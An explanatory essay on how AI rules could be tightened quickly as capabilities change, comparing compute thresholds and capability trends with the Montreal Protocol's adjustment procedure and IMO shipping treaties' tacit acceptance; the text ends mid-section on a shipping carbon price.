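# Designing AI rules that can tighten quickly as capabilities change

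## How rules change without a new law, and why AI strains them

Treaties and statutes on technical subjects usually have two layers. The basic text sets out the law's purpose, the duties it creates and the voting rules for changing it. The technical parts, often in an annex or schedule, contain details such as a list of chemicals, an emission limit or a date by which production must end. Amending the basic text requires the full procedure, such as ratification by each state for a treaty or a vote of the legislature for a statute, which can take years. Many laws therefore provide a shorter procedure for changing the technical parts.

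Legislators have several reasons to delegate this work. They rarely have the expertise to pick the right number, and often nobody does yet, because the evidence emerges only after the law is passed. They also have limited time, and voting separately on every new chemical would leave a parliament little time for anything else. Delegation also lets parties that agree on a law's purpose postpone disputes they may have about the figure. But the technical details often determine whom the law covers. For example, a statute that puts duties on developers of "frontier models", the most capable AI models at the time, has little practical effect until someone decides which models those are.

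### Five shorter routes

In majority adjustment, the parties to a treaty can change a limit or date by a majority vote that binds all of them, including those that voted against. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, works this way for substances it already controls. Lawyers call such a change an adjustment to distinguish it from an amendment.

Under tacit acceptance, a body of member states adopts a change and sets a date, and the change takes effect on that date unless enough states object first. Shipping treaties rely heavily on this method. The older method, explicit acceptance, requires enough states to formally accept a change before it takes effect, which can take a long time simply because governments are busy.

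The European Commission, the EU's executive, can use delegated acts to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, can block a delegated act by objecting.

In agency rulemaking, a regulator writes binding rules under powers granted by statute. Courts can strike these rules down, and the legislature can override them. In the United States, the regulator normally publishes a proposal and takes public comment before issuing a rule.

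With a preset trigger, legislators write a stricter obligation into the law in advance and tie it to a stated event. Once the event occurs, the obligation applies without a new decision about the rule, and stopping it generally takes a new law. This shifts influence to whoever measures the event.

All five take less time than amendment, but they can still be slow. In *Administrative Law Tools for More Adaptive and Responsive Regulation*, Gaudet and Marchant describe the "ossification" of agency rulemaking, in which procedural requirements, evidentiary burdens and judicial review make agencies slow to adopt rules and slow to revise them once the technology has moved. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025) proposes replacing parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the steps of US rulemaking. Agencies would get streamlined powers to revise rules repeatedly,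 along with "policy sandboxes", experimental periods of closer oversight with settings that regulators could tighten or loosen. But much of what slows an agency also lets outsiders contest its decisions.

### Compute thresholds

The technical part of an AI law is often a number, such as a compute threshold. Under such a threshold, developers take on extra duties if training a model uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

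A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations every second performs about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in a day, by the investment firm BOND's conversion. It would take some 116,000 days, or more than three centuries, to reach 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand such machines working together would take under twelve days.

Training compute is an appealing measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has generally brought more capability. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes compute growth as the key to AI progress, with algorithms and data also important. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ considerably in what they can do, and the relationship between compute and capability changes over time.

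To illustrate the drift, suppose legislators set the line at 10²⁵ FLOP in a year when the largest training run is exactly that size. Suppose also that each year the largest run triples and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given level of ability by two-thirds. Both rates are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

| Years after the line is set | Largest training run (FLOP) | Largest run divided by threshold | FLOP needed to match the year-0 leader |
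|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 27 | 3.7 × 10²³ |

At first, the rule covers only the leading model. Three years later, it covers every new model trained with at least 1/27 of the leader's compute, including those from any developer whose training runs lag the leader's by three years or less. Many of these models are weak compared with the frontier.

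With better algorithms, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in year three produces a much stronger model than a run of the same size did in year zero, and models under the threshold get stronger as well. The ability that worried legislators in year zero now takes only 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold. If the law was aimed at the frontier, the threshold is now too broad and has to be raised. If it was aimed at one dangerous ability, the threshold is too narrow and has to be lowered.

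Real growth rates are harder to determine, but tripling is a reasonable guess. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, two of the leading developers. Spending is only a rough guide to the size of the largest training run.

### The pace of AI in 2026

Price is one of the better-measured trends. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents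 a question. The cost falls fastest just after a level of performance first appears, at 66% a quarter, and roughly half as fast two years later.

These figures are fairly uncertain. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Even the lower rate would mean a tenfold fall in two years, which is how long a bill could plausibly take to pass and take effect.

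Scores on new tests have jumped even more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 gives a system unfamiliar turn-based puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal, then scores it by how few actions it needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in March 2026 humans could solve every environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that this score also needed the adapter. The gap between setups is a reason for caution about writing benchmark scores into law. If a rule applied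 to models scoring at least 80%, it would have covered GPT-6 Astra when tested with the adapter but not on the standard setup.

The third piece of evidence concerns a plainly dangerous ability, breaking into computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every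 time.

The tests show how badly an expert tester can misjudge the near future. The institute spent five months building the harder network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". The result does not describe what an ordinary user could do, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a setup error also affected the test. The two networks also differ, so comparing their results does not give a rate of progress.

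The institute had revised its estimates before. It also tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, measured by the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months; by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If lawmakers had set a schedule of future limits based on the November estimate, they would have had reason to redo it within three months.

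### Whether faster rules are the answer

Some scholars conclude from the same uncertainty that legislators should hold back. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technological forecasting is too unreliable to base legislation on, that early rules invite biased enforcement and capture by interested parties, and that judges should instead develop the law case by case. An essay in Lawfare argues that policymakers err far more often by acting rashly than by waiting, because mistaken policies become obstacles that outlast the technology they were meant for.

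This is a strong argument against detailed rules that nobody can easily revise, but a weaker one against rules with a working procedure for correction. The Lawfare essay itself calls for regulation with a limited duration. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* starts from a similar premise, that AI develops in ways nobody can predict, and criticizes the EU's hope of writing rules that will last. The worry about capture is harder to answer, because if officials can change a rule easily, lobbyists can keep asking them to change it. Three tests together therefore measure a procedure better than speed alone.

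Response time is the number of months between when a problem is publicly identified and when a changed obligation binds. Institutions tend to quote only a flattering part of this interval, such as the time from proposal to vote. If the AI Security Institute's announcement of 1 December 2026 counts as identifying a problem, and a regulator adopted a stricter security rule six months later and gave companies another eighteen to comply, the response time would be 24 months. At Roodman and Bye's average rate, the cost of a given benchmark score falls 169-fold in that time. The ability would probably have spread as well, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A duty on a few large developers may do little about something that people can run at home. Because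 warnings tend to build up gradually, the starting date is sometimes a matter of judgement, and a difference of a month or two between cases means little.

The second test is legitimacy, which covers consent, participation and review. Consent is whether the states or legislatures bound by the change agreed to it, or at least to the procedure behind it, participation is whether affected people and independent experts could comment before the decision, and review is whether a court or parliament can undo it afterwards. A procedure may do well on one of these and badly on another. Tacit acceptance, for example, rests on the consent of governments but may give the public no chance to comment.

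Capture means steering a rule away from its public purpose and toward the interests of those it regulates or another narrow group. It can work through delay, exemptions, or control of the technical evidence, most of which AI developers hold. A company's support for a change does not prove capture, since companies sometimes want what the public needs. A change that the law's stated purpose cannot explain is stronger evidence.

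All of these procedures can loosen rules as well as tighten them. A majority that can lower a limit can usually raise it, and an agency that can add an item to a control list, the annex or schedule naming what a rule covers, can often remove one. Automatic mechanisms can also work in either direction. An essay in The Regulatory Review proposes writing thresholds into the EU's AI Act that would force its revision. One example is the number of reported incidents, which would point toward tightening, and another is compliance costs for small companies, which would point toward loosening.

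Some legislatures add an anti-backsliding clause, which lets a regulator tighten a standard but not loosen it. Such a clause would be awkward for a compute threshold, because raising the threshold counts as loosening. The regulator could never exempt the weaker models that a fixed threshold comes to cover as training runs grow.

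## The Montreal Protocol: tightening limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by vote

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best-known chemicals that damage it are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It now has 198 parties. At their meeting in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

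The 1987 limits would have allowed half of CFC use to continue. The parties lowered the limit to zero through two adjustments, adopting the second just over five years after the signing.

### How an adjustment works

Paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the treaty's main article on limits, sets out the procedure for adjusting them. At least every four years, the parties must review the limits with the help of expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and they must base any adjustment on these assessments. A party can then propose a change, which the Secretariat must send to all governments at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

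At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and can vote only as a last resort. To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The UN then notifies every government, and the change binds all of them six months later unless the parties chose a different date. Governments that voted against it cannot opt out without leaving the treaty.

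The two six-month periods add up to a year, and the UN also needs time to send the notification. In the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), changes that the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 take effect on 5 August 1996, so the notice went out about two months after the meeting. Fourteen months is therefore a realistic minimum from proposal to legal force. The parties now hold ordinary meetings once a year, so a proposal that misses the deadline usually has to wait for the next meeting.

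The original treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The United States, the European Community and Japan together used well over half, so they could jointly block any proposal. Developing countries had little weight because they used little. The London Amendment, whose text is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), replaced the consumption requirement with the double majority.

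Suppose 140 developing and 50 developed countries vote under the new rule. A proposal needs 127 votes, including at least 71 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. A proposal supported by all the developing countries and 25 developed ones would fail despite having 165 of the 190 votes, because half of either group can block a proposal, although no single country can.

The 1987 treaty also scheduled a cut that was harder to cancel than to deepen. CFC limits would fall to 50% of 1986 levels in July 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A vote to tighten the schedule needed countries representing only half of consumption.

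### CFCs and HCFCs

Under the original schedule, developed countries had to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. The parties brought the schedule forward in London in June 1990 (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex I*, 1990) and again in Copenhagen in November 1992 (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex I*, 1992). This table shows the limits for developed countries as a percentage of 1986 consumption.

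| Year | 1987 treaty | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, in years of 1986 consumption | 4.85 | 2.45 | 0.5 |

The bottom row shows the total each schedule allowed over the seven years. London halved that total, and Copenhagen cut the remainder by four-fifths. The Copenhagen figures leave out "essential" uses, for which the parties could still permit some production after 1996.

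The London adjustment was much stricter overall, but it contained a concession on timing. It replaced the paragraph containing the 20% cut due in July 1993, so the limit was to stay at the 1986 level until the end of 1994. The concession hardly mattered, because the Copenhagen adjustment imposed a 75% cut from January 1994.

A tighter limit can also become law years before it has any practical effect. The London changes became law about eight months after the meeting, but their first real cut was not due until January 1995, more than four years after the meeting. Copenhagen's first cut came 13 months after the meeting. The scientific panel had reported in late 1991 that ozone loss over the populated middle latitudes was occurring in spring and summer, not only in winter, so the response took a little over two years. The first CFC limit, a freeze, began 15 years after the chemists Mario Molina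 and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in 1974. Most of that time was spent building the case for a treaty and negotiating it, which no adjustment procedure could have shortened.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007. The 2007 round dealt with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as a replacement for CFCs. HCFCs also damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed to speed up the HCFC phase-out by adjustment.

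The change was largest for developing countries. Their old schedule froze HCFC use in 2016 at the 2015 level and then required no cuts until a complete phase-out in 2040, according to a comparison by EFCTC, a European fluorocarbon industry body. The new schedule froze use in 2013 at the average for 2009 and 2010, then required cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 and 97.5% by 2030. The earlier baseline also mattered because under the old schedule, a producer that expanded until 2015 would have received a higher limit. For developed countries, the required 2010 cut rose from 65% to 75%.

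The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* traces the deal to six government proposals, which the parties merged by consensus. Developing countries got more than five years before their first new limit.

In 2018 the parties used an adjustment to loosen a rule. Developed countries could previously use their small remaining HCFC allowance only to service refrigeration and air conditioning. The adjustment also let them use it for existing fire-protection equipment and a few niche purposes, such as solvents for making rocket engines. This was a minor relaxation, and overall the parties have tightened the rules.

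### When the parties need an amendment

Adding a chemical to the treaty's lists requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 text was less clear about this because it referred to the ordinary amendment procedure but also said that a decision to list a new substance would take effect once two-thirds of the parties had voted for it. The London Amendment deleted the sentence about the vote.

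London and Copenhagen allow a fairly clean comparison, because at each meeting the same governments adopted both an adjustment and an amendment.

| Meeting | Adjustment in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 (8 months) | August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 (10 months) | June 1994 (19 months) |
| Kigali, October 2016 | none | January 2019 (26 months) |

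Adjustments took effect 9 to 17 months sooner than amendments, a useful but modest gain. The London dates come from the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) and a United Nations handbook. The handbook also gives the date for the Copenhagen adjustments, and the United Nations' *Entry into force of the amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (1994) gives the date for the Copenhagen Amendment.

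The larger difference is that an adjustment, such as one to the CFC schedule, binds all parties at once, while an amendment binds only those that join it. The Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants. They do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications and had them more than a year before it took effect, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), so ratification did not delay its start. But ten years after its adoption, 22 of the 198 parties had not joined, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported in November.

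Governments spent seven years negotiating the Kigali text, longer than ratification took. Limits for developed countries began about ten years after the first formal proposals in 2009, and limits for most developing countries began after 15 years, in 2024. A second group of developing countries starts in 2028. The amendment procedure explains only part of the delay, since governments also had to set separate timetables for four groups of countries and agree that an ozone treaty should cover a climate problem.

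Nitrous oxide may be the next substance added to the treaty. In July 2026 Lesotho described it as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty and proposed that the expert panels assess it. Lesotho withdrew the proposal for further consultation among African states. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and others objected that countries already had enough to do and that farming, a major source of the gas, was vital to their economies. Countries can't use the easier voting procedure to add nitrous oxide, because it applies only to substances already brought in by an amendment.

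### The unused vote

No adjustment has ever gone to a vote. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when the parties held an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok to fill seats on the committee that handles non-compliance, after Eastern European states had failed to agree on a nominee. The executive secretary hoped to avoid a vote, which "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", according to *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. The states then agreed on a candidate, and the parties approved the list by acclamation.

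It is hard to know how much the voting rule has contributed. A government that can be outvoted has a reason to settle early, and this may have helped in 1990 and 1992. But that reason is weaker if everyone expects consensus anyway. Recent meetings suggest that a few objectors can now hold up much of the parties' work. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that the parties, meeting in Nairobi in November 2025, dropped a decision on emissions from controlled chemicals used as feedstock (raw material for making other chemicals) because they could not agree on its wording. That was an ordinary decision and not an adjustment, but the parties habitually seek consensus on both.

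### Methyl bromide and the cost of exemptions

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers injected into soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The Copenhagen Amendment added it to the treaty, and adjustments in 1995 and 1997 set a phase-out date of 2005 for developed countries, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to allow.

The test for a critical use of methyl bromide was weaker than the test for CFCs. To keep using CFCs for a purpose, a country had to show that health, safety or the functioning of society depended on that use. For methyl bromide, it could argue that losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption". In both cases the country also had to show that it had no feasible alternative, but growers could argue that alternatives to methyl bromide cost too much or worked less well on their land.

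For 2005, the year methyl bromide was due to be phased out, the United States obtained exemptions equal to about 35% of its 1991 consumption. New production and imports could supply up to 30% of the 1991 level, which was also the ordinary limit for 2003 and 2004, so the ceiling on new supply for the largest user did not fall that year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported significant reductions in exemptions at the 2007 meeting, and the last American exemptions for strawberry fields were for 2016.

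This looks like capture through exemptions, though some growers faced real costs. Every year, a small industry with a lot to lose could press its government to ask for more exemptions, while the benefit of refusing was spread over the whole world. The parties also fully exempted quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, which kills pests in traded goods. In July 2026 the treaty's methyl bromide experts reported that atmospheric concentrations of the chemical had stopped falling because these uses continue, despite safe and effective alternatives. China and New Zealand had cut their consumption sharply over the past decade, while India and Pakistan had increased theirs.

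The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA over the exemptions, arguing that the agency's 2005 rule allowed more methyl bromide than the parties' decisions permitted. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group because the decisions were commitments between governments, which a US court could not enforce as law. The judges reasoned that if courts could enforce them, an international meeting could make American law without Congress, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

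The ruling was about decisions, which the parties use for exemptions, budgets and reporting. Adjustments have a firmer legal basis in the United States. The treaty makes them binding on all parties, and the Clean Air Act, the US law that implements the Montreal Protocol, expressly includes them in its definition of the protocol. The act also requires the EPA to speed up its schedule if the treaty's becomes stricter. The court's concern about lawmaking abroad could in principle extend to adjustments, and the case did not settle whether it does. For an international body to adjust AI limits, national law would need similar language, at least in countries whose courts reason this way.

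### Who supplies the evidence

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises the parties on whether substitutes exist and what they cost. It has 19 members and draws on more than 150 volunteer experts in five technical committees. Many of these experts have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals, since few other people know whether a new refrigerant will work in a given compressor. They may therefore have a stake in what the panel concludes. In 2012 the parties adopted a code of conduct for the panel, with rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest.

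In November 2025 Kuwait warned of conflicts of interest and bias in the panel's task force on funding. In July 2026, under questioning from the United States, the panel admitted that asking its own committees whether they needed restructuring might have introduced bias. Neither episode shows that an expert's conflict of interest changed a limit. The panel's more immediate problem may be staffing. The Secretariat pays travel costs for experts from developing countries, but experts from richer countries generally need another sponsor, and an employer with a commercial interest is an obvious candidate.

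In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 for the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' compliance costs. Of that, $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over. The previous package was $965 million, about half of it also carried over. The panel had estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks. Donors had argued that the panel's earlier estimates were too high and left large sums unspent, so the gap does not prove that the fund is short of money.

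The parties adopted 22 decisions at that meeting, on matters such as funding, a new technology for destroying chemicals and the panel's structure. They could not agree on how to set up new atmospheric monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. A year earlier, they had left unchanged a planned 2.5% allowance for servicing old HCFC equipment. Most current work under the treaty involves carrying out limits the parties have already set.

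### How far the conditions hold for AI

Several features of the CFC business made fast tightening acceptable. In the 1980s, at most a few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments could control supply at a small number of plants. The treaty also banned trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a producer could not escape the limits by moving to one of those countries and exporting back to members.

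Development of the most advanced AI is similarly concentrated, because few companies can pay for the largest training runs. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy the model at almost no cost, whereas every tonne of CFCs has to be manufactured. By Epoch AI's figures on open models, the concentration lasts a year or less for any given ability.

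Substitutes were probably the most important condition. The treaty restricted certain chemicals, but refrigeration remained available and customers hardly noticed the change. Progress was slower where substitutes were poor, even under the same treaty and voting rule. Examples include methyl bromide and halon 1301, which is used to put out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds. Developed countries stopped producing halons in 1994, but aircraft designs now in production will need halon 1301 for at least another 50 years. The panel's fire experts expect the recycled supply to run out around 2035, give or take four years.

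Whether an AI company has a substitute depends on what the rule restricts. If a rule requires stronger security for model weights or more testing before release, a company can comply and still sell much the same product. If it restricts a capability, there may be no substitute. For example, defenders want to buy models that are good at finding software flaws, but the same skill makes a model dangerous in the hands of an attacker. The ozone record suggests that governments could agree much more readily to tighten security and testing rules than to tighten limits on capability.

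Some producers stood to gain from strict rules. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It and other large chemical companies were developing replacements that could sell for more, and a global ban would create the market for them. Their interest in selling replacements helped the treaty, but it also influenced which chemicals came next. One group of replacements, HCFCs, needed its own phase-out, and consumption of another, HFCs, was growing by 10–15% a year by 2016. An industry that profits from a ban will tend to favor the replacement it can sell, whether or not that replacement is best for the public.

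AI companies have a weaker version of this incentive. No AI developer is known to have a safer and more profitable product that it could sell if its current one were banned. But a large developer can spread the cost of testing and security over more customers than a small one can, so it may welcome rules that burden its rivals. Its support could help the rules tighten faster, though it could also lead to regulatory capture.

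Developing countries had done little to cause the damage and wanted cheap refrigeration, so the London Amendment gave them a different reason to agree. It set up the Multilateral Fund to cover their agreed extra costs and acknowledged that their ability to comply would depend on the money. A country that could not meet its obligations because funding fell short could notify the Secretariat, and the parties could not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they considered the case.

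An AI fund would serve a different purpose. Most poorer countries do not train frontier models, so they have few factories or laboratories to convert. Under strict limits, they could lose access to useful systems or the chance to build their own later. Governments might offer subsidized access or computing power in return for consent, but it is much harder to put a price on a delayed industry than on converting a refrigerator factory.

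Verification was easier for ozone as well. Countries report how much they produce, import and export, and scientists can check the total against measurements of the atmosphere. These checks can reveal discrepancies even when the findings are unwelcome. For example, measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making one of the HCFCs, exceed the reported and estimated total by 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes. In 2025 the parties argued over whether a request for more analysis should mention eastern China, and eventually removed the reference. Outsiders have no equivalent way to detect every large AI training run, so regulators would have to depend more on company records, inspections and data on chips and power use.

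Finally, a kilogram of an ozone-depleting chemical does not become more destructive over time. Scientists sometimes revise their estimate of how much ozone it destroys, and Article 2(9) lets the parties update those figures. The parties could therefore keep tightening the limits toward zero, whereas governments may have to move a compute threshold both up and down as algorithms improve.

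## Shipping rules: changes that take effect unless states object

Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent to a new rule but exempts any government that objects in time. This is milder than the Montreal Protocol, which gives a majority more power than most treaties do because its adjustments bind even the governments that voted against them.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, oversees more than 50 shipping treaties and agreements. The two most relevant here are SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, and MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. The technical rules of both are in annexes, which committees of member governments update regularly.

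### Why silence came to count as consent

The 1960 version of SOLAS relied on explicit acceptance, meaning an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to how the agency's treaties work.

A government could block an amendment without opposing it, by never sending in the paperwork. The number of acceptances required also rose as the treaty gained members, and two-thirds of a large membership could be more states than the treaty had needed to take effect. In 1974 governments stopped waiting and wrote a new convention that included the stalled amendments and switched to tacit acceptance for later ones. The new convention also needed ratification, and it took effect only in 1980, 14 years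 after the first of those amendments.

The current rules are in Article VIII of SOLAS and Article 16 of MARPOL. The SOLAS article appears in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, and the MARPOL article appears in South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), on acts.co.za. Tonnage measures a ship's size and counts toward the state whose flag the ship flies.

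| Step | SOLAS 1974 | MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a committee considers a proposal | 6 months | 6 months |
| Vote needed to adopt | Two-thirds of the parties voting, with a third of all parties present | Two-thirds of the parties voting |
| Time allowed for objections | 2 years, or another period of at least 1 year | At least 10 months |
| Objections that block the change | More than a third of parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage | At least a third of parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage |
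| Wait after acceptance | 6 months | 6 months |
| Minimum time from adoption to force | 18 months | 16 months |

Including the notice period, a MARPOL change takes at least 22 months from proposal to legal force, compared with about 14 for a Montreal adjustment. Routine changes often take longer. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee adopted new test rules for ship engines and gave governments until 1 September 2026 to object, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session*. The rules take effect six months after that deadline, in March 2027, almost two years after adoption. But shipowners know the date when the rules are adopted and can order equipment to meet it.

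A government that objects to a SOLAS change is not bound by it, but other governments no longer have to accept its ships' safety certificates on the matters the change covers, so foreign ports could delay those ships. A government can also postpone a change for up to a year by giving notice, and other governments must still accept its ships' certificates during that time.

Tacit acceptance covers most of the technical annexes, while changes to the main articles still need explicit acceptance. MARPOL also has an exception that SOLAS lacks, and it became important in 2025. When the committee adopts a change to an annex, it can decide to require explicit acceptance for that change.

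### Port security after September 2001

The IMO's fastest well-known response followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*, its assembly of member states met ten weeks after the attacks, called for a review of security rules and scheduled a conference for December 2002. Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2002) reports that 108 SOLAS governments attended. They approved the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which requires security plans for ships and ports. A port can detain or expel a ship that has no valid security certificate.

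The conference adopted the code on 12 December 2002, gave governments until 1 January 2004 to object, and set 1 July 2004 as the start date, according to IMO's *Conference resolution 1 and related amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2002). The code took effect on schedule. The full response took just under 34 months, including 15 in which governments drafted and negotiated the code. The other 19 months, more than half the total, were a waiting period close to the SOLAS minimum, though ships and ports also needed time to prepare.

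Explicit acceptance would probably have taken much longer. SOLAS had 148 member governments by July 2004, according to UN News' *Strict new UN-sponsored maritime anti-terrorism measures come into force* (2004). Two-thirds of them, or 99, would have had to file formal acceptances, which is nearly as many governments as attended the conference.

SOLAS was a poor fit for port facilities because the treaty dealt with ships, not facilities on land. Governments extended it anyway because it offered "the speediest means" of bringing the measures into force, as the Hong Kong Marine Department explains. They limited the new port duties to the places where ships and ports meet and left wider port security for later work.

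The code also has two faster mechanisms. It defines three security levels, and each government can raise the level for its ships and ports when a threat grows. The stricter measures in the ships' and ports' security plans then apply without a treaty amendment. The second half of the code contains recommendations, which the IMO's safety committee can revise under its ordinary rules, with no objection period. An AI treaty could similarly set tiers of security measures in advance and let national authorities decide when to move between them. Its success would depend heavily on how far governments trusted one another to raise the level when they should.

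The conditions for quick action were unusually good. The assembly decided unanimously to develop the measures, and major trading countries had a strong interest in the rules and the power to turn away ships that ignored them.

### A carbon price for ships

The Net-Zero Framework tested the same kind of procedure on a subject where governments disagreed. Shipping produces nearly 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 IMO members set a goal of net zero by around 2050. The framework, a new chapter in MARPOL's annex on air pollution, would apply to oceangoing ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which account for more than 85% of the sector's emissions. It would limit emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, with stricter limits every year.

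Ships that missed the limits would have to buy credits from cleaner ships or pay into a new fund, which would reward clean fuels and help developing countries. The price for missing the looser of two limits was $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026).

The environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, as IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO's climate deal sets course for net zero* reports. Approval only sent the text to governments for review. To adopt it in October, supporters needed two-thirds of the votes cast by the 108 parties to the air pollution annex, not counting abstentions. They had won about 80% of the votes cast in April. But the United States had stayed away from that meeting, and the shipowners' association BIMCO later called the support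 "less than impressive" because so many states abstained.

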